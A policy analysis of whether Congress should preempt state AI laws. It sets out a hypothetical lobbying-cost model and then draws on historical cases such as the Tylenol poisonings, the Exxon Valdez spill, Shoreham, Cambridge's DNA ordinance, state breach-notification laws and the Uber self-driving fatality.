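A hypothetical example shows how much the similarity of state rules matters. The first state rule costs the AI industry 10 units. Each additional rule costs 4 if it differs, because companies need new procedures, but only 0.5 if it is nearly identical. A federal ceiling that replaces all the state rules costs 12 to follow and 6 to lobby for, for a total of 18.

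| States with a rule | Cost if the rules differ | Cost if they are nearly identical | Cost of the federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | 22 | 11.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 46 | 14.5 | 18 |
| 17 | 74 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 78 | 18.5 | 18 |

The industry prefers the federal law once there are four differing state rules, or 18 if the rules are nearly identical. If a single state's rule has a cost above 18, the industry prefers the federal law as soon as that one rule exists. The number of state laws is therefore a poor measure of the pressure for preemption, particularly for frontier AI, where the state laws are fairly alike.

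The example assumes that lobbying always succeeds. If the chance of success is one half, the industry still pays 6 to lobby and has an even chance of being left with the state rules. Lobbying is then worth it only once those rules cost more than 24, which happens with the 5th differing rule or the 30th nearly identical one. But companies can act on what they expect. If they expect ten states to pass differing rules at a total cost of 46, it makes sense to approach Congress after the first state does so.

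A moratorium changes the result much more, because the industry then has no federal rule to follow and pays only the 6 for lobbying. That is less than the cost of one state rule, so lobbying is worthwhile even with only one state rule, provided that the chance of success is above 60%. A company that wants to avoid regulation could therefore make the same complaint about a patchwork of state rules as a company that wants a single federal rule.

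The industry is also made up of companies with competing interests. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance team over many customers, and might welcome a strict rule that a smaller rival can't afford. Each company would also like the others to pay for the lobbying. The example counts only costs to companies, and leaves out the accidents that a rule might prevent, even though preventing them is the reason for the rule.

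### Should Congress set a floor or a ceiling?

The industry in the example wants a federal ceiling, because a floor would add another rule to the four differing or eighteen nearly identical ones that states already have. It is less clear that the public should want one. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that ceilings and floors differ in more than direction. Under a floor, a state can still tighten a rule that proves too weak, and a court can still hear an injured person's claim, which may bring out facts that the regulator never had. A ceiling that also bars such claims leaves the whole decision to one institution at one time, so Buzbee prefers to call it a "unitary federal choice".

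Buzbee argues that this institution can get things wrong for reasons that include poor information, inertia and capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. With a ceiling, nobody else can correct the mistake, so a bad or outdated rule may last for years. This objection seems especially strong for AI, because a testing standard written for this year's models could be obsolete before Congress returns to the subject.

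Buzbee (2012) describes preemption battles as typically a clash between long-term protection and the anti-regulatory preferences of industry and some officials. That is too harsh on a company that would accept a strict rule if it were the only one. Supporters of ceilings reply that the purpose is certainty, since manufacturers can plan properly only if they know which rules will apply. Some also appeal to the Constitution. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Untereiner (2007) traced preemption to the Framers' wish to protect federal law from interference by state and local governments. This argument supports Congress's power to preempt, but it isn't a reason to prefer a ceiling to a floor.

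The best argument for ceilings rests on Johnston's point that a state has too great an incentive to regulate when its residents get the benefits and outsiders bear the burden. A state with few AI developers might be in that position. If its market is large enough for a California effect, its legislature could in practice decide how a model works for people in every other state, who have no vote there. A floor wouldn't prevent this, because states could still set stricter rules.

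But the benefits of state rules also cross state lines. If California makes a developer test a model for dangerous abilities, people in Texas are safer too, and California has no special reason to count their safety when it decides how much testing to require. So states could regulate frontier AI too little as easily as too much. The argument about who pays supports a national standard, but it supports a ceiling on state rules only if Congress can set that standard about right and keep it up to date.

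Carlson suggests extending the arrangement for cars to other fields, so that one state may go beyond the federal standard and the rest choose between the two. Companies would face at most two rules, and the country could see how the stricter one worked before Congress imposed it on everybody. With the invented costs above, the industry would pay 22 (12 for the federal rule, 6 for lobbying and 4 for one differing state rule), which is less than it would pay if matters were left to the states and five or more of their rules differed. Congress would still have to pick the state, and members who dislike California's AI laws would presumably object to picking California.

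## When did accidents with other technologies lead to national rules?

A mid-air collision in 1956, a series of poisonings in 1982 and an oil spill in 1989 each led to national rules in the United States. These cases test the idea that harm leads states to adopt differing rules, and that companies then ask Congress for a single national rule. The poisonings came closest to that sequence, but the federal government acted when few local rules existed.

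### The Tylenol poisonings

Over a few days in late September and early October 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, an over-the-counter painkiller. Someone had put cyanide into capsules and probably returned the boxes to shop shelves. By 5 October the manufacturer, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, was recalling Tylenol nationwide. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) puts the value of the recall at $100 million.

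The poisonings were a crime, not an accident, and according to ABA Journal's *Sept. 29, 1982* nobody has solved them. An equivalent event involving AI would count as misuse. The poisonings are still useful for studying how governments respond, because none of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event concerns intent. But after a murder, legislators can also punish the conduct itself, which they often can't do after an accident.

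The bottles had met all federal packaging requirements. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required seals on eye drops and contact lens solutions, because shoppers had been using them in the store and putting them back. Its general rules on drug containers covered deterioration and contamination in storage, but not tampering. The FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, told a House subcommittee on 15 October that tampering had been too "uncommon and sporadic" to need an industry-wide response. The Alaska State Legislature (1983) kept his testimony and the FDA's rule in its file on a state bill.

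Local governments acted within days. On 4 October Cook County, which includes Chicago, approved an ordinance requiring shops to sell non-prescription drugs in sealed containers. The city of Chicago banned the sale and use of Tylenol products and put a similar packaging ordinance before its council. Massachusetts legislators opened hearings on a similar measure on 12 October. When the FDA published its rule a month after the county acted, it described the county's ordinance as approved and the city's only as submitted.

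The drug industry offered to help write a federal rule, partly to avoid a patchwork of state and local regulations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tylenol case unlikely to affect nondrug packaging*. Johnson & Johnson supported a uniform federal regulation in its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker*, who was the health secretary. At the FDA's suggestion, the manufacturers' trade association set up a committee of packaging experts. On 14 October its board recommended a standard requiring each package to have a barrier or indicator that showed if anyone had opened it, and a label telling customers what to look for.

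The FDA adopted that standard on 5 November, 32 days after Cook County's ordinance. It already had the power to regulate how companies make and package drugs, so it didn't need a new statute. It skipped the usual public comment period on the grounds that delay would be dangerous, and took comments after the rule was final. Manufacturers could choose their own technology, and the rule listed eleven acceptable kinds, including shrink bands and blister packs. Capsules and liquids had to comply by February 1983, tablets by May 1983, and older stock still in shops by February 1984.

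The FDA declared that its rule preempted any state or local packaging requirement "not identical to it in all respects", including the deadlines. Cook County's ordinance was due to take effect about a month before the first federal deadline and covered all non-prescription drugs, including the skin products, toothpaste and insulin that the FDA had exempted. The county would have had to give up both the earlier date and the wider coverage.

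Some of the FDA's reasons resemble those that companies now give for a single AI rule. If each jurisdiction required its own kind of seal, the patchwork would force manufacturers to run separate production and distribution systems, and prices would rise. If one large market required a particular seal, manufacturers might use it everywhere, a "California effect" that would defeat the federal decision to let them choose. The FDA was also concerned that, because packaging machinery was scarce, an early local deadline could make companies compete for the same machines and delay protection for products that were easier to poison.

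The rule was cheap to follow. The FDA estimated that it would affect about two billion packages a year and cost one or two cents for each. The agency expected that most manufacturers would have changed their packaging anyway, to reassure customers or, in some cases, to comply with state and local rules. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983), a survey of drug companies and packaging suppliers, found that drug prices had risen by considerably more than the companies' costs per package. The industry's support for the rule may be a poor guide to how companies would respond to a rule that is expensive or threatens their main product.

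States kept their criminal law, and Congress passed its own, the Federal Anti-Tampering Act, in 1983. The Alaska bill made it a crime to tamper with food, drugs or cosmetics with intent to injure someone, and a state senator wrote that the Tylenol case had no doubt prompted it. FDA (1994) later proposed changing the wording of the packaging standard from "tamper-resistant" to "tamper-evident", which is a more modest claim.

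### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956, two airliners that had left Los Angeles minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. It was then the deadliest accident in American commercial aviation.

Congress had regulated aviation since 1926, and by 1956 one federal body wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents while another ran air traffic control. But much of the sky was still uncontrolled, and pilots there had to see and avoid each other. The military controlled its own flights, so civilian controllers could not keep every plane apart.

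States had passed aviation laws since the 1910s, but they did not run competing systems of air traffic control. Some local governments did try to limit flights. Cedarhurst, a village near what is now Kennedy Airport in New York, banned flights below 1,000 feet in 1952, but federal courts blocked the ban before Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The main coordination problem was within the federal government. Airlines and pilots broadly supported a single civilian agency with authority over the whole airspace, which is different from asking Congress to displace state law.

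The collision was one of several events that led to the new agency. President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a modern air traffic system in February 1956, over four months before the accident, and Congress created a temporary planning board in 1957. In April and May 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a new agency the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. This history fits Kingdon's account quite well, because a proposal was already far along when the later accidents made it urgent. It also supports the suggestion that repeated accidents matter more than a single one.

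The 1958 act created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and gave it power over the use of the airspace. Fifteen years later, the parties to a case about noise were still disputing how much power the act had taken from cities.

The city of Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from its airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected only one regularly scheduled flight, an 11:30 p.m. Sunday departure to San Diego. The airport's owner sued, joined by the airlines' trade association, and they won in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc. v. City of Burbank* (1970) and again on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court also ruled for them, five to four, in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973).

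No federal statute expressly barred local curfews. The majority found field preemption, mainly because federal law regulated aircraft noise so thoroughly after Congress passed a further act in 1972. Its practical argument was that if many cities copied Burbank, airlines would squeeze their flights into the hours before each curfew, which would increase congestion and might make the noise worse when people minded it most. The FAA would also lose flexibility in controlling traffic. This is a strong form of the worry that local rules will proliferate, since planes in a network affect each other in a way that bottles of painkillers do not.

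The four dissenters replied that the 1958 act was meant to combine powers scattered among federal bodies, and that Congress was mainly concerned with safety and had not been thinking about noise. Committee reports on the 1972 act stated that it would leave the division of power between federal and local government unchanged. The dissenters would have required much clearer evidence before striking down a rule that protected residents' sleep. Even the federal government's lawyers had argued against preemption, though they conceded that local governments could not manage the airspace.

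A national system built for safety thus came to displace local rules on a different problem, though only after later statutes and a close vote. The same could happen with AI. If Congress created a detailed licensing system for dangerous models, a court might later have to decide whether the system also displaced state rules on chatbots and children, even if nobody had discussed children when the bill passed.

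The Burbank decision left local governments with some power. The Supreme Court struck down the city's use of its general police power but left open what a city could do as the owner of an airport. The justices noted that Burbank's might be the only major airport that was privately owned, so the exception for owners was a large one. Airport owners later imposed noise limits, until Congress restricted new ones in 1990. The 1958 act also preserved existing legal remedies, so injured passengers and bereaved families could still sue under state law.

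### Oil tankers and the *Exxon Valdez*

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Nobody died in the grounding. The oil spread along about 1,300 miles of coast, killed an estimated 250,000 seabirds and closed fisheries that local towns depended on.

The Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972 already let the Coast Guard regulate how companies built and operated tankers. Several other federal statutes made polluters pay for spills, but their liability limits and compensation funds differed. The general limit for a ship was $150 per gross ton, or about $14 million for one the size of the *Exxon Valdez*. Exxon eventually spent over $2 billion on the clean-up.

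Some states had wanted stricter rules long before the spill. Washington passed a tanker law in 1975, when it expected large shipments of Alaskan oil through Puget Sound. The law banned the largest tankers, required other large ones to take on a local pilot, and required many of them to have safety features such as double bottoms or use tug escorts. Atlantic Richfield, an oil company with a refinery on the sound, sued.

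In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down Washington's design requirements and size limit for tankers but upheld its tug escort requirement. The Court reasoned that Congress had wanted uniform standards for building tankers, so a state could not turn away a ship that met the federal ones. But a state could make rules that responded to the conditions of a particular waterway, as long as they didn't conflict with federal decisions. Washington could therefore require tugs unless the Coast Guard adopted its own tug rule or decided that none was needed.

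States had more freedom to decide who paid for a spill. The Supreme Court had upheld a Florida liability law in 1973, and by the 1980s many coastal states had such laws, some with no limit on what a polluter might owe. Oil and shipping companies wanted Congress to replace these laws with a single federal system with predictable limits. The House repeatedly passed bills along those lines, but opponents in the Senate, including George Mitchell of Maine, would not give up the state laws. Birkland's work on oil spills describes how the *Exxon Valdez* spill broke the deadlock in Congress, much of which was over these state laws.

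The companies lost the argument over liability when Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, without a dissenting vote on the final version in either chamber. The act raised the general liability limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton, or about $114 million for a ship like the *Exxon Valdez*, and removed the limit in cases such as gross negligence. It also set up a fund to pay up to $1 billion per spill for costs that the polluter didn't cover. A savings clause let states impose additional liability and requirements concerning oil spills, so a shipowner may owe more under state law than the federal limit.

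For ships, the act set a stricter national standard. New tankers had to have double hulls, and companies had to retire older single-hulled ones in stages up to 2015. Fifteen years earlier, Washington had asked for double bottoms, a less complete form of the same protection. A federal ceiling had stopped the state from requiring a safety feature that Congress later thought necessary. This supports Buzbee's objection that nobody else can correct a federal rule that proves too weak. It doesn't show that Washington's law would have prevented the Alaskan spill, since the law applied only in the state's own waters and barred tankers as large as the *Exxon Valdez* from Puget Sound.

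Washington State read the savings clause as permission to go further. During the 1990s it issued rules on how tanker crews trained, stood watch and communicated. An international association of tanker owners sued, and the federal government sided with it after more than a dozen foreign governments complained. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down four of the rules and sent the rest back to the lower courts. The Court noted that Congress had put the savings clause in the part of the act that covers liability and compensation, and was unwilling to read it as overturning the division of authority in *Ray*.

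The result is a field in which the states' power depends on what kind of rule they make:

| State measure | What the state may do |
|---|---|
| Tanker design, such as double bottoms | Nothing beyond the federal standard (*Ray*) |
| A general ban on very large tankers | Not allowed, because federal law leaves size limits to the Coast Guard (*Ray*) |
| Local pilots | Require them on ships in foreign trade, but not on those trading between American ports (*Ray*) |
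| Tug escorts in local waters | Require them unless the Coast Guard decides otherwise (*Ray*) |
| Crew training, English skills and watchkeeping | Washington's general rules not allowed (*Locke*) |
| Reports of accidents anywhere in the world | Not allowed, because federal reporting duties are exclusive (*Locke*) |
| Payment for spill damage | Go beyond the federal limits, under the savings clause of the Oil Pollution Act |

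This division makes sense because a ship cannot change its hull or its crew's training at each state border, but its owner can pay different amounts for damage in different states. The two are not fully separate, though, because liability also influences design. If one state makes shipowners pay without limit, they have a reason to run safer ships everywhere. This is presumably why the oil industry, which wanted uniform rules, cared so much about state liability laws.

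The ruling on accident reports may be the most relevant to AI. Washington required reports of accidents anywhere in the world involving tankers bound for its waters. The reports would have helped the state identify dangerous ships, and they cost much less than a new hull. The Court still held the requirement preempted, because it concluded that Congress had made the Coast Guard the only source of such duties. A state law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents could face a similar challenge if Congress created a thorough federal reporting system. But the Court refused to apply the presumption against preemption in *Locke* because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest years. The federal government has no comparable history of regulating AI, which limits the analogy.

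### What the three cases share

All three events involved products or vehicles that routinely cross state lines. A state that set its own rules for drug packaging, flight schedules or ship hulls would have affected people in other states. Before each event, the federal government also had an agency with relevant expertise, or at least most of the parts of one. This especially helped after the poisonings, when the FDA could act without waiting for Congress.

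Each time, federal officials introduced their own rule. The FDA required sealed packages, the FAA controlled air traffic, and the Coast Guard enforced ship standards. These rules limit state regulation in different ways, but all of them set federal requirements, which makes them poor precedents for a moratorium on state AI laws.

An existing patchwork of state and local laws was not the main cause of national rules in any of these cases. In aviation, Congress was mostly reorganising the federal government. After the poisonings, only one county had approved a packaging ordinance, and the FDA and the industry acted to prevent the differing rules they expected other places to adopt. The tanker case comes closest to a real conflict between state laws and a demand for uniformity, but the argument over preemption delayed federal legislation for years. If the same happens with AI, a campaign for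 preemption could delay the federal rule that its supporters say they want.

These cases were chosen because national rules followed, so, like the crises in *Policy Shock*, they can't show how often national rules follow an accident. A fairer sample would also include accidents after which the federal government set some rules but the states kept substantial power over the same technology, as happened with nuclear plants.

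## When did authority stay divided after an accident or a scare?

No single federal rule displaced the states in nuclear power, genetic engineering or the handling of stolen personal data. Of the three, nuclear power is most like drugs, aviation and tankers, because a federal regulator was already responsible for safety when the accident happened.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

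Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government regulates reactor safety, and since 1975 it has done so through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). States kept their existing power to regulate electricity companies, including the power to decide whether an area needs a new plant and what customers will pay for it.

California used that older power in 1976 to set two conditions for new nuclear plants. For each one, the state's energy commission had to find that there would be enough room to store spent fuel. The commission also could not certify any new plant until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. No method had been approved, so the second condition was in effect a moratorium. Legislators passed the conditions as a milder alternative to a ballot measure on nuclear power, which voters rejected that June.

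The Three Mile Island accident, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, too late to have prompted California's law. One reactor partly melted down and released radioactive gases. News 12's *Power of the People* calls it the most significant commercial nuclear accident in US history.

Two electricity companies argued that federal law preempted California's conditions. In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers. The justices agreed that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state could not block a reactor on safety grounds. But California had given an economic reason. A plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut early or cost customers far more than planned. The Court accepted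 this reason and declined to investigate legislators' private motives. It did not rule on the storage condition, since nobody knew whether the state would ever refuse a plant under it.

After this decision, the same moratorium could be valid or void depending on the purpose a state gave for it. The test is generous to states, which could probably exploit it easily. If Congress gave a federal agency sole authority over the safety of AI models, a state might still limit data centres because of their effect on electricity bills.

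States also kept their law on damages. Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plant that made plutonium fuel, and in 1974 plutonium contaminated her and her apartment. She died in a car crash soon afterwards. Her father sued the operator, Kerr-McGee, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate a victim. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law did not preempt such an award. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the Court reasoned that Congress had left states powerless to regulate the nuclear industry but had meant to preserve state remedies for injured people.

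The dissenters reasonably objected that punitive damages are a form of regulation. A company that has to pay $10 million for handling plutonium carelessly will change how it handles plutonium. The majority accepted that there was some tension between allowing these damages and leaving nuclear safety regulation to the federal government, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it.

### How Suffolk County used a federal safety rule

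The Long Island Lighting Company was building a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York, when the Three Mile Island accident happened. After the accident, the NRC began requiring a plant's owner to have an evacuation plan and test it in an exercise before the plant could get an operating licence. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts 1986), a memo to the White House counsel, explains that local officials typically took part in these exercises.

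Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, began work on an emergency plan in 1982 and came to believe that no plan could work. In February 1983 it told the NRC that emergency preparedness for an accident at Shoreham "does not and will not exist", and asked the agency to end the licensing process. The county argued that the NRC's own rules did not allow it to license the plant without the county's participation. Suffolk had no authority over reactor safety, but federal law did not force it to help with an evacuation. The state of New York and the town of Southampton also withdrew their support.

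The company wrote its own plan, and the dispute went on for years. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a plant's owner could assume that state and local officials would respond in a real emergency, even if they refused to plan for one. The NRC approved Shoreham for full power in April 1989, but the plant never ran above 5% power. The company had already agreed to sell it to the state for $1 in exchange for ten years of annual rate increases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. Shoreham took 22 years and over $5 billion to build, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*.

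The county's refusal delayed the plant but did not stop it on its own. Richard Kessel, a state consumer official during the dispute, told the Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal. Customers were also angry with the company because a 1985 storm had left some of them without power for up to two weeks. Still, without the delay, the plant might have opened before the state could buy it.

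Here an accident led to a stricter federal rule, which gave a local government more power. A federal AI law could have the same effect if it depended on local cooperation. For example, if Congress required developers to rehearse their response to a serious accident with the local emergency services, a city could delay a model by refusing to take part.

### Genetic engineering in Cambridge

In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, restricted recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, although the research had not hurt anyone. Harvard University planned a special laboratory for it, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé. In a press release quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned of a creation that "slips beyond control". After two crowded hearings, the council voted five to four for a three-month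 moratorium on certain experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

A citizens' panel used the time to study the research and recommended that it continue under extra safeguards. The Cambridge City Council turned the recommendations into an ordinance in February 1977. The ordinance required institutions to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all their laboratory staff to prevent accidents. In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial work.

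Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which Cambridge Day (2026) credits to the debate of 1976. This is hard to show, because Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. But it seems clear that the ordinance did not drive the industry out.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research, issued federal guidelines in June 1976, but it could enforce them only on institutions that took its money, so private companies could ignore them. In the spring of 1977 many researchers asked Congress for uniform national rules, according to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Harvard wanted those rules to override local ones. It withdrew its support for a House bill when an amendment weakened the override clause, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. A later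 version of the bill restored the clause.

Senator Edward Kennedy's bill offered researchers much less. It had no strong override of local rules, and it would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with non-biologists holding six of the eleven seats. Researchers fought the bill because it would have added a new federal regulator while still leaving them to deal with city councils.

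Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reports that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm had by then come to think the research was safe, and that they lobbied against the strictest provisions. Kennedy gave up on the bill in September 1977.

In March 1978 the House Commerce Committee approved a bill that would have barred states and cities from setting their own standards. Two weeks later a House science subcommittee approved one that would have let a state regulate only where "necessary" to protect local health. *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* points out that such a standard usually requires strict proof of danger. A city would have struggled to provide that proof before an accident. Neither bill became law, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines starting in January 1979.

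The dispute over preemption delayed the federal bills, but the change in scientific opinion probably did more to end them. Both of the 1978 House bills would have restrained the cities, so Congress might have found a compromise if enough members had still thought a law was needed. The Cambridge case shows that fear alone can produce a local rule. It also suggests that if the feared accident does not happen, Congress may lose interest while the local rule remains in force.

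### Stolen data and the fifty state laws

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California payroll database with personal information on about 265,000 state employees. According to Littler, an employment law firm, some of the victims were state legislators, and the state took several weeks after detecting the breach to tell anyone. Senator Steve Peace already had a bill on personal information before the legislature, which amended it repeatedly that year. The resulting law, California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), was signed that September and took effect in July 2003. It required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorised person had obtained their unencrypted personal data.

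Outsiders committed these crimes, but the law regulated the organisations that held the data, and those organisations opposed it. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents investment funds, told Peace that notices would cost Californians millions of dollars a year without reducing identity theft.

No other state followed for almost two years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal data on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as business owners. According to Regan's *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (2009), the company had to inform the Californians among them and told people in other states only after the publicity. Within days, legislators in Georgia, where ChoicePoint was based, proposed a law modelled on California's. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) counted 26 states considering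 security bills by April.

| Date | States with a breach notification law |
|---|---|
| April 2005 | 1 |
| December 2006 | 34 |
| June 2009 | 44 |
| 2018 | 50 |

ChoicePoint looks like a strong example of a focusing event, and an official at the National Conference of State Legislatures said as much in Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015). But the public might never have heard of the breach without California's law. *Data Security* (Stevens, 2006), a report for Congress, found that such breaches had come to light largely because of that law. So the first state law helped publicize the breaches that persuaded other states to copy it. Laws that make AI developers report accidents could spread in the same way, provided the reports become public.

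Companies asked for a federal law almost immediately. In May 2005 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, proposed one to avoid the burden of many state laws. Members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills in that Congress, and six got through committees. Several House bills would have preempted state law, and the advocacy group Consumers Union said that one of them would leave consumers worse off than no federal law, according to InternetNews' *Data Breach Bills Crowding Congress*. Regan blames the deadlock on preemption, disagreement over what notices were for and whether they worked, and the fact that several committees had a claim to the subject. Congress did pass narrower laws, including one for veterans' records after a breach that affected 26.5 million people, and another for health records.

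The breach notification laws of the fifty states and the District of Columbia still differ in 2026. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) found that 20 of the 51 set a deadline for telling consumers: 30 days in five, 45 in ten and 60 in five. The rest use phrases such as "without unreasonable delay". A company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but deciding whether it has to notify anybody is harder. About 30 laws excuse a company if harm is unlikely, but Arizona's test is "substantial economic loss", other states' tests concern misuse of the data, and some states require notice regardless of harm. Dempsey writes in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource* that these tests are essentially impossible to reconcile.

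Even so, a company could generally obey all the state laws by sending a notice whenever any state required one. It would have to pay for postage and face some embarrassment, and some customers would get warnings they did not need.

The states have also kept changing their laws. In 2025, California replaced its vague standard for the timing of breach notices with a 30-day deadline. Only about 10% of the state's notices from the previous few years would have met that deadline, counting those for which the relevant dates were known. A federal ceiling on state requirements would have ruled out the change.

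Congress still has no general breach notification law and has turned to wider privacy bills. The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, would preempt any state law that "relates to" its provisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*. An aide told S&P Global (2026) that the bill was not meant to displace breach notification laws, but *The SECURE Data Act*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, warns that the bill might override some state-law claims over data breaches. The warning is reasonable because the Supreme Court read "related to" broadly in the case of airline fares.

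The California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) opposes the bill and wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. It estimates that the bill would take away rights that over 100 million Americans have under state law. Two earlier privacy bills, in 2022 and 2024, failed partly because lawmakers from California and other states would not give up their states' laws. In September, experts interviewed for *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) saw almost no chance of a federal privacy law passing before the end of the year.

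### Six cases compared

| Case | Did an accident or crime precede local action? | Did industry want a federal law or rule? | Did a federal agency already have authority? | Who ended up in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug packaging | Yes, the Tylenol poisonings | Yes | Yes, the FDA | Federal government |
| Aviation | No. Cedarhurst limited low flights four years before the Grand Canyon collision | Yes, a single civilian agency | Yes, but split between several bodies | Federal government, with some power for airport owners |
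| Oil tankers | No. Washington acted 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill | Yes, with limited liability | Yes, the Coast Guard | Federal government for ship design, both for liability |
| Nuclear power | No. California acted almost three years before Three Mile Island | It already had one, and argued that it displaced California's | Yes, the NRC | Federal government for safety, states for economic questions and damages |
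| Recombinant DNA | No accident had occurred | Researchers did at first, then fought the Senate bill | Only over research with federal funding | NIH for the research it funded, some cities and states for the rest |
| Data breaches | Yes, the payroll hack and then ChoicePoint | Yes, after 2005 | Only in some industries, such as banking | States, with federal rules for some industries |

The four technologies that had a federal agency with authority over the whole industry ended up with binding national safety rules, and the two without one did not. The other two factors match the outcomes much less closely. Accidents or crimes came before local action on both drug packaging and data breaches, but those two cases had opposite outcomes. Industry wanted federal rules in nearly every case, so its wishes cannot explain why only some industries got them.

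The agencies' powers also help explain how authority was divided within a field. The NRC regulated reactor safety but not electricity prices, and California kept that power. The Coast Guard regulated ships' hulls, while coastal states could make polluters pay. Shoreham is an exception, because the NRC had full authority over the plant's safety but still could not get it running against local opposition.

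However, six cases can prove very little. A factor that has nothing to do with the outcome, and is present in four of the six cases at random, would still match the four cases with national safety rules one time in 15. With three independent factors of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is almost one in five, and it is easy to find more than three in the history. The entries in the table also depend on judgement. If "authority" meant a single agency in full control, aviation before 1958 would count as a no, and the match would fail.

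The agency may not be the cause of federal authority, because Congress tends to create regulators for activities that already seem national, such as shipping, or that began under federal control. Nuclear technology was a government monopoly until 1954, so it would probably have had federal safety rules whichever agency existed in 1979.

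## What did self-driving car crashes do to city, state and federal rules?

Cars had a federal safety regulator long before self-driving cars existed. In the six earlier cases, the technologies that had a federal safety regulator ended up under national safety rules. Self-driving cars are so far an exception, although they have had several well-publicised accidents and their makers have wanted a national law since at least 2017.

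### Who regulates a car without a driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how companies design and build vehicles, and can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws. Driving software falls into both areas, because it is part of the vehicle and does the driving.

Under a 1966 federal statute, once NHTSA sets a standard for some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. But NHTSA has no standard for how well software must drive, so states have been largely free to decide whether companies may run self-driving cars. California requires permits, while Arizona and Texas required much less for years.

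Many states also limited their cities' power over self-driving cars. Tennessee stopped cities from banning them in 2015, Texas ruled out local regulation in 2017, and Florida followed in 2019. The first two laws came before a self-driving car had killed any pedestrian, so accidents can't explain them. California also leaves its cities little power. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

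### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact, which was probably enough time to brake from 43 miles per hour, KQED reported. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path for her each time. The software's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. When the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, 1.2 seconds remained before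 impact. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television show.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

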